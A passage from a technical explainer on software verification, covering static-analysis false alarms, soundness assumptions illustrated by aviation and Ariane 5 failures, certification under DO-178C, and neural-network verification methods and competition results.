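Overestimates for individual tasks can also add up. In the earlier example of three tasks on one processor, task C had a period of 50 ms and always finished within 28 ms. If the tool overestimated each task's running time by 25%, the calculated response time for C would rise to 37.5 ms, which is still acceptable. At 50%, it would exceed 50 ms, and the engineers would have to reject a schedule that works or buy a faster processor.

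### Whether to tolerate alarms

If engineers can't remove an alarm by tuning, they can review the code by hand and decide that no real execution produces the reported error. Souyris and Delmas accept that this can complete a proof but call it error-prone and time-consuming. At half an hour per alarm, reviewing 1,000 alarms would take one person more than twelve working weeks. Changing the program could mean repeating much of this work.

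Reviewers may also come to expect every alarm to be false. In the Airbus case, a more precise analysis eliminated 456 of the 467 alarms. A reviewer who had dismissed all 467 unread would have been right about at least 97% of them but would have missed the division by zero. That error was much easier to find among the remaining 11.

Another response is to raise fewer alarms by giving up some soundness. Livshits and colleagues defended this approach, which they called "soundiness", in a 2015 manifesto in Communications of the ACM. A "soundy" analyser handles most of a language soundly but deliberately ignores a few features that are hard to analyse. In Java, for example, a program can build the name of a method as text while it runs and then call that method. A sound analyser that can't work out the name has to assume that almost any method might run, which can make its other results too imprecise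 to use. Livshits and colleagues ask tool builders to state which features their tools ignore.

A tool that looks for bugs in ordinary software can reasonably skip parts of a program to reduce false alarms. Each genuine bug it finds is useful even if it misses others, and developers will stop reading its reports if most of the warnings are false. Engineers working on flight-control software, however, want to conclude from an empty report that no errors exist, and they can't do so if the tool has skipped part of the program.

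If a soundy analyser's list of ignored features is complete, its results are sound for any program that uses none of those features, and a tool can often check this from the source code. This brings the two positions closer, because such an analyser resembles Astrée, which also covers only a restricted class of programs.

### How often today's verifiers answer

The Competition on Software Verification, SV-COMP, tests fully automatic tools on programs with known answers. The 2026 edition had 36,402 tasks in C, each combining a program with a property such as the absence of overflow. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports that each tool had up to 15 minutes of processor time per task. It could answer that the property holds, answer that it fails, or give no answer.

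A correct proof earned two points and a correctly reported violation one. A false alarm lost 16 points and a wrong proof 32. Under these rules, a guess raises the expected score only if it has more than a 94% chance of being right, so tools do better to abstain when they are unsure. Where the competition requires evidence for an answer, the answer earns points only if a separate program confirms that evidence.

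The three top-ranked tools across all the C tasks had these results, with the fourth column calculated from the others:

| Verifier | Solved | Correct but unconfirmed | No usable answer | False alarms | Wrong proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAutomizer | 16,550 | 736 | 19,106 | 7 | 3 |
| CPAchecker | 21,632 | 930 | 13,836 | 4 | 0 |
| Symbiotic | 16,158 | 347 | 19,892 | 2 | 3 |

CPAchecker solved more tasks than UAutomizer, but UAutomizer won because the scoring gives small categories as much weight as large ones. The tools failed to give a usable answer on 38% to 55% of the tasks, but their answers were rarely wrong. UAutomizer got ten of its 17,296 answers wrong, or about one in 1,700.

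The false-alarm column is not comparable with the Airbus counts, because a false alarm in SV-COMP is a definite claim that a correct program is wrong. An Astrée alarm reports only a possible error, so it corresponds to an abstention in SV-COMP.

Goblint, an analyser based on abstract interpretation, earned all its points from proofs. It proved 10,364 properties with no wrong proofs, in about 24 hours of processor time. UAutomizer proved 11,686, with three wrong proofs, in about 200 hours. Mopsa, which also uses abstract interpretation, came first on the 4,394 tasks from real software, such as Linux device drivers. It solved 1,920 (44%) without a mistake.

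Infer, a tool designed to find bugs rather than to prove their absence, scored −131,447 in the largest category, a loss of about nine points per task. No team was maintaining its entry, so the result may understate what it can do. Even so, it shows that a useful bug finder can perform very badly when users assume that a program is correct because the tool reports no bugs.

The error rates of the leading tools may be higher on other programs, because the tasks are public and during a training phase the teams can see their results, fix their tools and submit new versions. However, nobody tunes the tools for each program as the Airbus engineers did, and the tasks are much more varied than control code. Many involve features that Astrée's family of programs excludes, such as concurrency.

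## What a soundness claim covers and what it assumes

When a sound analyser answers "proved", it has proved a conditional statement. In full, the claim is:

for every sequence of inputs in I, every run of the program that the model M allows has the property a.

Property a might be the absence of runtime errors. I is the set of inputs the user specified for the analysis. M is a model of the programming language and the machine, which fixes details such as the number of bits in an integer. If the real inputs fall outside I, or the real machine does something that M excludes, this doesn't make the analyser unsound, but its result doesn't apply.

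Astrée's users write some of these conditions into a configuration file. Cousot and colleagues mention the ranges of certain inputs and the maximum running time. The running time can matter because the counter that is safe over a ten-hour flight overflows after about 248 days. In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned that the Boeing 787's generator control units had such a counter. If the units stayed on for 248 days, they could all shut down at once and cut the aircraft's electrical power. The FAA ordered airlines to switch the power off at regular intervals, which made the limit on running time a maintenance requirement.

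### A program that steers the wrong way

This program has no runtime errors:

```
repeat for ever:
    read error                  (between -180 and 180)
    rudder = error / 6
```

Here `error` is how many degrees an aircraft points to the right of its intended heading, and a positive `rudder` turns it to the right. An interval analysis puts `rudder` between −30 and 30 and raises no alarm. But an aircraft that points slightly to the right will turn further right. If each pass turns it by a tenth of the rudder angle, the error grows by a sixtieth per pass, so an error of 1° exceeds 90° after 273 passes. The correct program computes `-error / 6`, for which the analysis gives the same interval.

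To tell the two programs apart, somebody has to state another property, for example that `rudder * error` is never positive. A tool can then prove it for the correct program and refute it for the other. But an engineer who misunderstood the sign convention may make the same mistake in the property. When a tool generates the code from a block diagram, engineers often treat the diagram as the specification. Bertrane and colleagues point out that the specification itself then has no specification. If the diagram has the wrong sign, the code will have the same error and still match its specification.

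### Values from a faster rocket

The first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a runtime error in software reused almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

The software ran in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movement. One function aligned the sensors before launch. It had no purpose after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of an Ariane 4 requirement about interrupted countdowns. It converted a value related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the value was too large and the conversion failed.

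The processor then shut down, as its specification required. The backup unit ran identical software and had failed in the same way one 72-millisecond cycle earlier. The flight computer treated a diagnostic pattern from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

The outcome of a static analysis would have depended on the assumed inputs, though people often cite this accident as an argument for the method. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the value is 40 times the horizontal speed. If the user specifies that the speed stays below 500, the value stays below 20,000 and the analyser correctly proves the conversion safe under that assumption. If the actual speed reaches 1,000, the value is 40,000 and the conversion fails despite the proof. With no bound on the speed, the analyser would raise an alarm.

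The developers had already done something similar by hand. They examined every operation that could raise an exception and found seven variables at risk. To keep the processor's load below 80%, they protected only four. They left the other three unprotected, including the one that caused the failure, because they believed the values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against trajectory data, and the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the system's specification. If an analyser had raised an alarm, an engineer might well have dismissed it with the same argument.

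The Board recommended that every mission-critical device carry a declaration of its operational limits, which would have exposed the conflict with the new trajectory. *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996) treats the accident as a case in system engineering. This seems fair, since the code met its specification, which was written for a different rocket.

The same problem arises on a smaller scale whenever an engineer adds an assumption to silence an alarm. Kästner and colleagues (2010) describe a program that copies a switch position from a 32-bit variable into an 8-bit one. Astrée raises an alarm because it must allow for any 32-bit value. The switch has only eight positions, so the engineer adds a directive that limits the variable to the range 0 to 7, and the alarm disappears. Kästner and colleagues warn that somebody must recheck such directives whenever the program changes.

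Bertrane and colleagues suggest more cautiously letting each input take any value its hardware register can hold. A 12-bit register can't deliver a number above 4,095, whatever happens at the sensor. This assumption is much harder to violate, but it may bring back false alarms. To avoid them, the program has to check for implausible readings itself, which it should do anyway because sensors fail.

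### From source code to machine code

Astrée analyses C, but the aircraft runs machine code, and the C standard leaves many decisions to the compiler. Suppose `next()` returns the next reading from a sensor, and a program contains this line:

```
x = 100 / (next() - next() + 2);
```

If the readings are 7 and then 5, a program compiled to evaluate from left to right computes 100 / 4 = 25. If it is compiled to evaluate from right to left, the divisor is 5 − 7 + 2 = 0, and the program divides by zero. According to Cousot and colleagues, Astrée assumes evaluation from left to right and raises an alarm wherever the order could matter. It also has an option for systems that, contrary to the standard, don't set certain variables to zero at the start.

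Compilers also contain bugs. In 2011 Xuejun Yang, John Regehr and colleagues at the University of Utah reported more than 325, which they found by compiling randomly generated programs with several C compilers and comparing the results. Every compiler they tested sometimes turned a valid program into wrong machine code without warning.

Cousot and colleagues list three ways to make a proof about source code apply to the machine code. Developers can prove the compiler correct once, for all programs. They can check after each compilation that the machine code matches the source, a method called translation validation, which Astrée uses. Or they can translate the proof along with the program and check it again on the machine code.

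CompCert is a C compiler of the first kind. Xavier Leroy and colleagues at Inria, the French computer-science institute, developed it together with a proof in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. Its main theorem is roughly this:

if CompCert compiles a program S to assembly code C, and no run of S has undefined behaviour, then everything C can do is something S allows.

"Everything C can do" refers to the inputs it reads, the outputs it sends, and whether it stops. The theorem needs the condition on S because the C standard places no restriction on the behaviour of a program that reads outside an array or divides by zero. A sound analyser can prove that condition, as long as it uses the same model of the C language as the compiler.

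CompCert's theorem covers the translation of a parsed program into assembly code. It doesn't cover the preprocessor that runs first, or the assembler and linker that turn the assembly code into a file the processor can run. It depends on formal descriptions of C and of the processor, which people wrote by hand. It doesn't limit running time or stack memory, so engineers need separate tools for those.

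The Utah group spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert and found no wrong code from its verified parts. They did find errors in the unverified parts, including one in the description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the rule that a certain offset must fit in 16 bits. CompCert therefore produced an out-of-range offset of −44,432, but the assembler rejected it, so no wrong program resulted.

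### A bit that flips

Even a proof about machine code assumes that memory returns the value the program last stored there. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 cruising at 35,000 feet suddenly pitched down. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent copy of the US National Transportation Safety Board's records, lists a loss of about 100 feet and 22 minor injuries. The pitch-down lasted four or five seconds, according to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigators. It probably happened as one elevator aileron computer (ELAC) took over from another; these computers move the surfaces that control pitch and roll.

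Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November that its analysis of the event showed intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls depend on. Kammel and Philip (2025) reported in *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* that about 6,000 jets might need the fix. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ordered airlines to replace ELAC version L104 with the earlier L103+ before the next flight. The agency warned that, in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could overload the aircraft's structure.

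The investigation is still open, and the role of radiation is Airbus's finding, not an official conclusion. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July 2026, lists an ELAC malfunction as a "possible contributing factor" and doesn't mention radiation. *Responding to Space Weather (Solar Radiation) Vulnerability* (2025), a paper from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, describes a weakness in a particular combination of software and hardware.

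The suspected mechanism is a single event upset, in which one high-energy particle changes a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. A small program shows why a proof about source code can't cover it. The earlier program that steps through the first four entries of a five-entry table contains this line:

```
if n = 3 then n = 0 else n = n + 1
```

An interval analysis proves that n stays between 0 and 3. If a particle flips the bit of n that is worth 4, a value of 2 becomes 6. The program then reads outside the table, and because n is never 3 again, it continues to positions 7, 8, 9 and so on. If the test were `n >= 3`, the program would make one bad read and return to 0. The two versions behave identically in the analyser's model, because n is never above 3 there.

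Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, reports that industry guidance advises programmers to avoid tests for equality. The main protection is redundancy, in which several computers perform the same calculation and outvote one that has a random fault. Redundancy couldn't have saved Ariane 5, because both units had the same software fault.

Software can add its own protection. For the landing gear of the A380, Daniels and his colleagues stored three copies of each critical value, so that the program could detect a damaged copy and restore it from the others. Such code conflicts with the usual model of C, in which copies that the program always updates together are always equal. An analyser may report the repair code as unreachable, and an optimising compiler, even a verified one, may remove it. Programmers prevent this by declaring the copies `volatile`, meaning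 they can change at any time. The analyser must then allow for unexpected values at every read, which makes false alarms more likely.

Daniels suspects that L104 introduced a function that the other computers didn't cross-check, and that its software lacked this kind of protection. He presents this as a guess, because Airbus has published no details.

### Errors in the analyser

An analyser is a large program, so it has bugs. In 2012 Cuoq and colleagues tested Frama-C with the Utah group's random program generator and found and fixed fifty bugs. Some such bugs make an analyser unsound. Careless rounding is a typical cause of unsoundness, and it has led verifiers of neural networks to give wrong proofs.

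One remedy is to prove the analyser correct. In 2015, Jacques-Henri Jourdan, Leroy and colleagues presented Verasco, a verified analyser for C programs without recursion or dynamic memory allocation. Like Astrée, it combines intervals, octagons and other abstract domains. They proved, with Coq checking the proof, that if Verasco raises no alarm for a program, the program has no undefined behaviour. Verasco and CompCert use the same formal description of C, so together they guarantee that the assembly code CompCert generates from such a program is free of these errors too.

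The soundness proof doesn't have to cover every part of Verasco. Because the analyser checks every invariant it guesses, only the check has to be correct, and a bug in widening could make the analysis less precise but not unsound. For general polyhedra, an unverified library does the hard calculations and supplies evidence that a small verified program can check.

Verasco provides this assurance but runs slowly. In tests on programs of a few hundred lines, it took minutes to analyze some of them, whereas Astrée analyzed the whole A340 program in 80 minutes. Verasco's guarantee also depends on the correctness of Coq, the formal description of C, and the tools that turn the Coq development into an executable program.

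### What a proof earns in certification

Aviation authorities judge airborne software mainly by DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in December 2011. It has not been replaced in practice; Daniels, who helped write it, still refers to its supporting guidance in May 2026. DO-178C assigns software a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure would have no effect on safety. Level A software must meet 71 objectives, most of which call for evidence about requirements, code or tests.

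A supplement, DO-333, allows developers to use proofs as part of this evidence. Developers must use a notation with an exact mathematical meaning, justify the soundness of the method, and state and justify every assumption. The supplement's examples include assumptions about the target computer and the ranges of data. Developers must therefore state and justify I and M, which nobody did for the horizontal velocity of Ariane 5.

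The credit given for a proof depends on what it proves. A proof that runtime errors are absent contributes to a single objective, the accuracy and consistency of the source code. It is only part of the evidence for that objective, which also includes matters such as stack use and worst-case running time.

A proof that each function meets a complete contract can replace unit tests, as it did at Airbus for the A380. If the proof concerns source code, developers must also show that it holds for the machine code. Without the unit tests, they also can't measure how much of the code those tests exercise. DO-178C normally requires this measurement because unexercised code may point to a missing requirement or an unintended function. DO-333 instead requires other evidence, including evidence that the requirements are complete and that the program contains no code without a purpose. Whatever they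 prove, developers must still run some tests on the real computer.

Developers must also qualify any tool whose output they rely on without checking it, following a companion document, DO-330. The strictest of its five qualification levels, TQL-1, applies to tools such as a code generator for level A software, because a bug in the generator could put an error into the aircraft's software. An analyser can miss an existing error but can't introduce one, so it normally needs only TQL-5, the least strict level. For software at levels A and B, this rises to TQL-4 if developers also use the analyser's results to justify skipping some other activity.

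At TQL-5, developers mainly have to show that the tool meets their needs on the type of computer and with the settings the project uses. AbsInt sells kits with test programs for showing this for Astrée. The standard doesn't require a machine-checked proof like Verasco's, so confidence in an analyser's implementation usually comes from running it on examples with known errors.

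## Verifying a neural network on its own

A neural network is also a program, and in some ways a simpler one than the flight-control code of the A340. Its designers choose the operations, and a training procedure adjusts the constants, called weights, until the outputs fit a set of examples. A verifier needs only the operations, the weights and a specification that relates inputs to outputs. It doesn't have to work out the network's purpose from the weights, which nobody can do.

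### A program without loops

A ReLU network alternates weighted sums with the function max(0, x), called a ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit". This one has one input, two ReLUs and one output:

```
a = max(0, x)
b = max(0, x - 0.5)
y = a - b
```

Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and the specification requires y to be at most 0.6. Each ReLU is an `if` statement that returns its input when that is positive (the ReLU is then *active*) and zero otherwise. The network is therefore loop-free code, with four paths:

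- if x ≤ 0, both ReLUs are inactive and y = 0;
- if 0 < x ≤ 0.5, only the first is active and y = x;
- if x > 0.5, both are active and y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5;
- the path with only the second ReLU active needs x ≤ 0 and x > 0.5, which is impossible.

The maximum is 0.5, so the requirement holds. The same procedure works for any ReLU network with fixed weights and any specification made of linear inequalities, so verifying such networks is decidable. The difficulty is the number of paths, which can reach 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, in a network with 300 ReLUs.

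Guy Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange later repaired flaws in the proof and showed that the problem stays NP-hard even with a single layer of ReLUs. It is in NP because, given which ReLUs are active in a violation, a verifier can confirm the violation by solving one system of linear inequalities.

Verifying a ReLU network is NP-hard because the network can encode a Boolean satisfiability problem, in which each variable must be set to true or false so that every clause is true. Suppose true is 1, false is 0, and one clause is "p or not q or r". The unit max(0, q − p − r) gives 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Inputs between 0 and 1 must not count as solutions, so the network also computes p − max(0, 2p − 1), which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and positive in between. With such a quantity for every clause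 and variable, the problem has a solution exactly when some input makes them all zero. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes test problems of this kind, which need one ReLU per clause and two per variable. Their correct answers are known in advance, so they are useful for finding bugs in verifiers.

### Smooth functions and unlimited inputs

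Many networks replace the ReLU with a smooth function such as the sigmoid, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which rises gradually from 0 to 1. In 2023, Omri Isac and colleagues proved that verifying these networks is decidable if and only if an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and the exponential function. Tarski had posed that problem decades earlier, and it was still open in 2023. The open problem affects only exact answers. The method of Gao and colleagues already covers the sigmoid if the inputs are bounded and a small numerical margin is acceptable.

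Verification becomes undecidable again when a network can run for an unlimited number of steps. A recurrent network feeds some of its outputs back as inputs on the next step, so it is a program with a loop, and with exact arithmetic it can simulate a two-counter machine. The unit max(0, 1 − n) tests whether a counter n is zero, because it gives 1 if n is 0 and 0 for any larger whole number. If p and q are each 0 or 1, max(0, p + q − 1) computes "p and q", because it gives 1 only if both are 1. These units are enough to select the machine's next instruction and to increment or decrement a counter. Therefore, no algorithm can decide, for every recurrent ReLU network, whether a given output ever becomes 1.

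Transformers, the networks behind large language models, take sequences of any length. Sälzer, Eric Alsmann and Lange studied transformer encoders as theorists usually define them, and proved that no algorithm can decide for all of them whether some input sequence produces a given result. The question becomes decidable if the transformer computes with a fixed number of bits, though answering it can still take exponential time or longer. These results don't apply to a controller that turns five sensor readings into a command, because its input has a fixed size and it runs once per clock tick. Verifying a ReLU network of this kind is decidable.

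### Three attempts at one bound

A large network has too many paths to follow them all, so verifiers use over-approximations, as analysers of ordinary programs do. The small network above illustrates what each kind of over-approximation can prove.

**Intervals.** If x lies in [−1, 1], then a lies in [0, 1]. The input of the other ReLU lies in [−1.5, 0.5], so b lies in [0, 0.5]. Then y = a − b lies in [−0.5, 1]. The upper bound of 1 is too high to prove that y is at most 0.6. This bound combines a = 1, which needs x = 1, with b = 0, which needs x ≤ 0.5, because intervals don't record that a and b depend on the same x.

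**Linear relaxation.** A relaxation encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. An upper bound on y = a − b needs an upper line for a and a lower line for b. These are a ≤ (x + 1)/2 and b ≥ α(x − 0.5), so

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − α(x − 0.5).

With α = 0, the right-hand side reaches 1 at x = 1, which is no better than the interval bound. With α = 1, it reaches 1.5 at x = −1. With α = 1/2, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 0.75 everywhere. This is the best slope, but 0.75 is above 0.6, so the verifier must return "unknown".

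**Splitting.** The verifier can treat x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0 as separate cases. If x lies in [−1, 0], both ReLUs are inactive and y = 0. If x lies in [0, 1], then a = x, and the lower line with α = 1 gives b ≥ x − 0.5. Therefore y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5, which is the true maximum and completes the proof.

Interval bounds can also prove the requirement with enough splitting. A verifier that keeps halving any interval on which the proof fails needs ten pieces, eight of them between 0.5 and 1, while linear relaxation needs two.

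### Bound propagation and branch and bound

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how the verifier α,β-CROWN applies these ideas to large networks. It rewrites the property as F(x) > 0 for every x in a box, meaning that each input has a lower and an upper limit. For the small network, F(x) = 0.6 − y. The tool then works in four steps:

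- it bounds the input of every ReLU;
- it encloses each ReLU between lines that are valid for those bounds;
- it combines the lines, layer by layer, into a single linear function of the network's inputs that never exceeds F;
- it computes the minimum of that function over the box, by taking the lower limit of each input with a positive coefficient and the upper limit of each input with a negative one.

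This is called **bound propagation**. If the minimum is positive, the property holds. For the small network, the minimum before the split is 0.6 − 0.75 = −0.15, which is too low to prove the property. After the split, the minimum in the harder case is 0.1. The α in the tool's name stands for the adjustable slopes, which the tool changes step by step to raise the minimum.

If the minimum is not positive, the tool splits the problem and bounds each part again, a method called **branch and bound**. Li and colleagues describe splitting the box, which suits a controller with a handful of inputs, but halving each input of a 3,072-input image once would give 2^3072 boxes. For image networks, tools usually split on a ReLU instead, into one case where it is active and one where it is inactive. In the small network, splitting x at 0 splits both the box and the first ReLU, because x is also that ReLU's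 input.

Many ReLUs are **stable**, meaning that their input stays positive or stays negative over the whole box. A stable ReLU is linear there, so it needs neither a relaxation nor a split. When the box is small, most ReLUs are stable, which is why proofs about tiny changes to an input are much easier than proofs about all inputs.

Splitting on ReLUs must end once every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive, because the network is then linear and the answer is exact. With exact arithmetic and no time limit, the method is sound and complete for ReLU networks. In practice, it relies on pruning most cases early. According to Li and colleagues, a graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of parts at once.

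Splitting alone can be slow to show that a property is false, so most tools also search directly for a counterexample, often by repeatedly moving the input in the direction that makes the violation worse. For example, evaluating the network at x = 1 gives y = 0.5, which disproves the requirement that y be at most 0.4.

### What separate relaxations cannot prove

Without a split, no choice of lines could have brought the bound of 0.75 below 0.6. At x = 0.5, the relaxation of the first ReLU allows a to be as high as 0.75, and the second ReLU correctly gives b = 0. These values satisfy the tightest convex relaxation of each ReLU taken separately, so any method that relaxes the ReLUs one at a time must allow y = 0.75. In 2019 Hadi Salman and colleagues called this limit a "convex relaxation barrier". They found that on realistic networks, even the best relaxation of this kind often left a large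 gap between what could be proved with it and what was true.

A constraint on both ReLUs together, a − b ≤ 0.5, would close the gap here. It resembles the constraints on pairs of variables in the octagon domain. α,β-CROWN can add such constraints, known as cutting planes, but not all of them. A complete set for a large network would give exact answers, so finding one is as hard as the original problem.

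### Training for verifiability

The precision of a bound depends on how a network computes its output as well as on what it computes. This network gives the same output as the earlier one for every x:

```
a = max(0, x)
c = max(0, 0.5 - a)
y = 0.5 - c
```

Intervals alone now give an exact bound on y, without linear relaxations or splitting. If a lies in [0, 1], then 0.5 − a lies in [−0.5, 0.5], c lies in [0, 0.5], and y lies in [0, 0.5].

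Rewriting can also make a network harder to verify. Kaulen and colleagues describe Relusplitter, a tool that replaces stable ReLUs with equivalent combinations of unstable ones. On a set of 220 problems that included networks altered this way, α,β-CROWN settled 171, and no other tool settled more than 77.

*Certified training* computes bounds on a network's outputs over a small box of inputs around each training example, often using intervals, and reduces the worst error that those bounds allow, whereas ordinary training reduces only the error on the example itself. Certified training therefore favours weights for which the bounds are tight.

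Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give results for six image classifiers trained this way. For each of 10,000 test images, α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds to prove **local robustness**, meaning that the network's answer stays the same within a small region around one given input. Here the region allows every colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, to change by a fixed number of steps. The four networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, gave these results:

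| Allowed change | Network | Correct | Correct and proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2 steps | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8 steps | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8 steps | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

This training reduces accuracy. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of these images correctly, whereas the networks trained for a change of eight steps misclassify more than 40% of unchanged images. For a change of two steps, the wide network looks less robust than the standard one, but it may only be harder to verify. If it is robust on every image for which verification timed out, it is robust on 74.6% of images, compared with at most 72.6% for the standard network.

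### ACAS Xu

The best-known test problems for network verifiers come from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its original design looked up advice in a table too large for typical avionics computers, so engineers trained networks to approximate the table. Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on these networks in 2017.

There are 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs in six layers. Their five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The system chooses a network based on the previous advice (five possible values) and the time until the aircraft are at the same altitude (which the designers divided into nine values). Each network scores five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

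Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties. One requires that if the other aircraft is directly ahead and coming closer, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. The exact version defines "directly ahead" as a distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet and a direction within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, so the property covers a continuous range of encounters, not a list of test cases. But it concerns only the advice at one moment, not whether the aircraft then miss each other.

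Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, which makes 4 × 45 + 6 = 186 problems. Kaulen and colleagues recall that verification originally took from seconds to days and that some runs never finished. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47, where the trained networks really do violate the properties.

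### Competition results

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP, has compared tools every year since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150, so guessing is about as risky as in SV-COMP. The participating teams vote to decide which problems go in the regular track, the main part of the competition.

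α,β-CROWN won in both 2025 and 2026. Its results in the regular track were as follows, with the number left open calculated from the others:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 2,699 | 3,373 |
| Proved | 1,493 | 1,982 |
| Refuted | 1,082 | 1,182 |
| Settled | 2,575 | 3,164 |
| Left open or answered wrongly | 124 (4.6%) | 209 (6.2%) |

In 2026 the regular track included several sets of problems that had previously been in the separate extended track, among them vision transformers. The larger share of open problems that year therefore doesn't mean that the tool became worse.

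The totals also make verification look easier than it is for large networks. In 2025, 1,080 of the problems concerned two tiny networks that classify sentences, each with about 4,000 weights. All 124 open problems concerned image classifiers:

| Problem set | Weights per network | Inputs | Problems | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 0 |
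| CORA image classifiers | 0.6 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 180 | 27 |
| MetaRoom (moving camera) | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 100 | 1 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 25 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 71 |

The CIFAR-100 figure is high partly because the organisers of that set removed every image for which simple bound propagation was enough. Network size alone does not reliably predict difficulty. In the extended track, α,β-CROWN settled all 18 problems about VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. Some of these problems allow only one pixel to change, which probably leaves most of the network's ReLUs stable.

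Collins Aerospace contributed problems about networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last. One type of property requires the estimate to move in the right direction as the readings change, and another requires it to stay in an expected range for given ranges of readings. Six tools settled all 62 of these problems in 2025. The networks have up to 262,000 weights, so verifying a realistic avionics component of that size is feasible when someone can state the property.

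Ladner and colleagues report on two new entrants in 2026. SuperSimple searches for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation, but never splits. It settled 1,551 problems (46%), but only 544 of these were proofs, compared with the winner's 1,982. Most of the winner's proofs therefore probably depend on splitting or other refinements. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 problems settled. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The organisers found no incorrect answers from Vibecheck, but they had no independent way to check most of its 1,947 proofs.

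### Real numbers and machine numbers

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the result can depend on the machine. In 2025 the organisers found that some counterexamples violated a property on the machine where they were found but not on the one used for the evaluation. Different processors and libraries add the same numbers in different orders, so their rounding errors differ. If an output lies extremely close to the limit, this difference can decide whether the network violates the property.

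The organisers therefore scored the competition twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that missed a violation by at most 10⁻⁶. They counted a proof as wrong if another tool supplied a counterexample that they accepted. The tools' answers were the same both times, but the counts of incorrect results differed widely:

| Tool | No tolerance | Tolerance of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
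| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

SobolBox is unsound by design. It estimates the range of the outputs from sampled inputs, so it can miss an extreme value. Its developer calls its proofs unsound but high-confidence. Part of NNV's method gives only a probabilistic guarantee, which may explain NNV's errors on image classifiers.

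The lower counts are underestimates. On the sentence classifiers, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 647 of the 1,080 properties. If those counterexamples are genuine, at most 433 properties can be true, yet without a tolerance SobolBox received credit for 795 proofs, of which at least 362 must be wrong. On CIFAR-100, NNV received credit for proofs on 190 of the 200 problems and α,β-CROWN refuted 29, so the two tools contradicted each other on at least 19 problems.

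SoundnessBench tests for this failure directly. Its designers hid counterexamples in the networks where ordinary searches rarely find them, so all 50 of its properties in 2025 were false. They therefore consider any reported proof a likely sign of a bug. NeuralSAT reported proofs of 12 properties and CORA of 18. All 30 claims earned points when scored without the tolerance and were penalised when scored with it.

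A tolerance changes the requirement being checked, so a checker can accept both a proof and a counterexample. Suppose the largest possible output is exactly 0.6. The requirement y ≤ 0.6 then holds, but a checker that allows an error of 10⁻⁶ would also accept a counterexample with y = 0.6.

For 2026, the organisers required a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly, and they ran the network with fixed versions of the software. A counterexample that misses a violation by at most 10⁻⁴ earns full points but no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof. The count of incorrect results includes both wrong proofs and much less serious faults, such as missing counterexamples. It was 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, 1 each for CORA and α,β-CROWN, and 955 for Agate, a new tool whose developer blames a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

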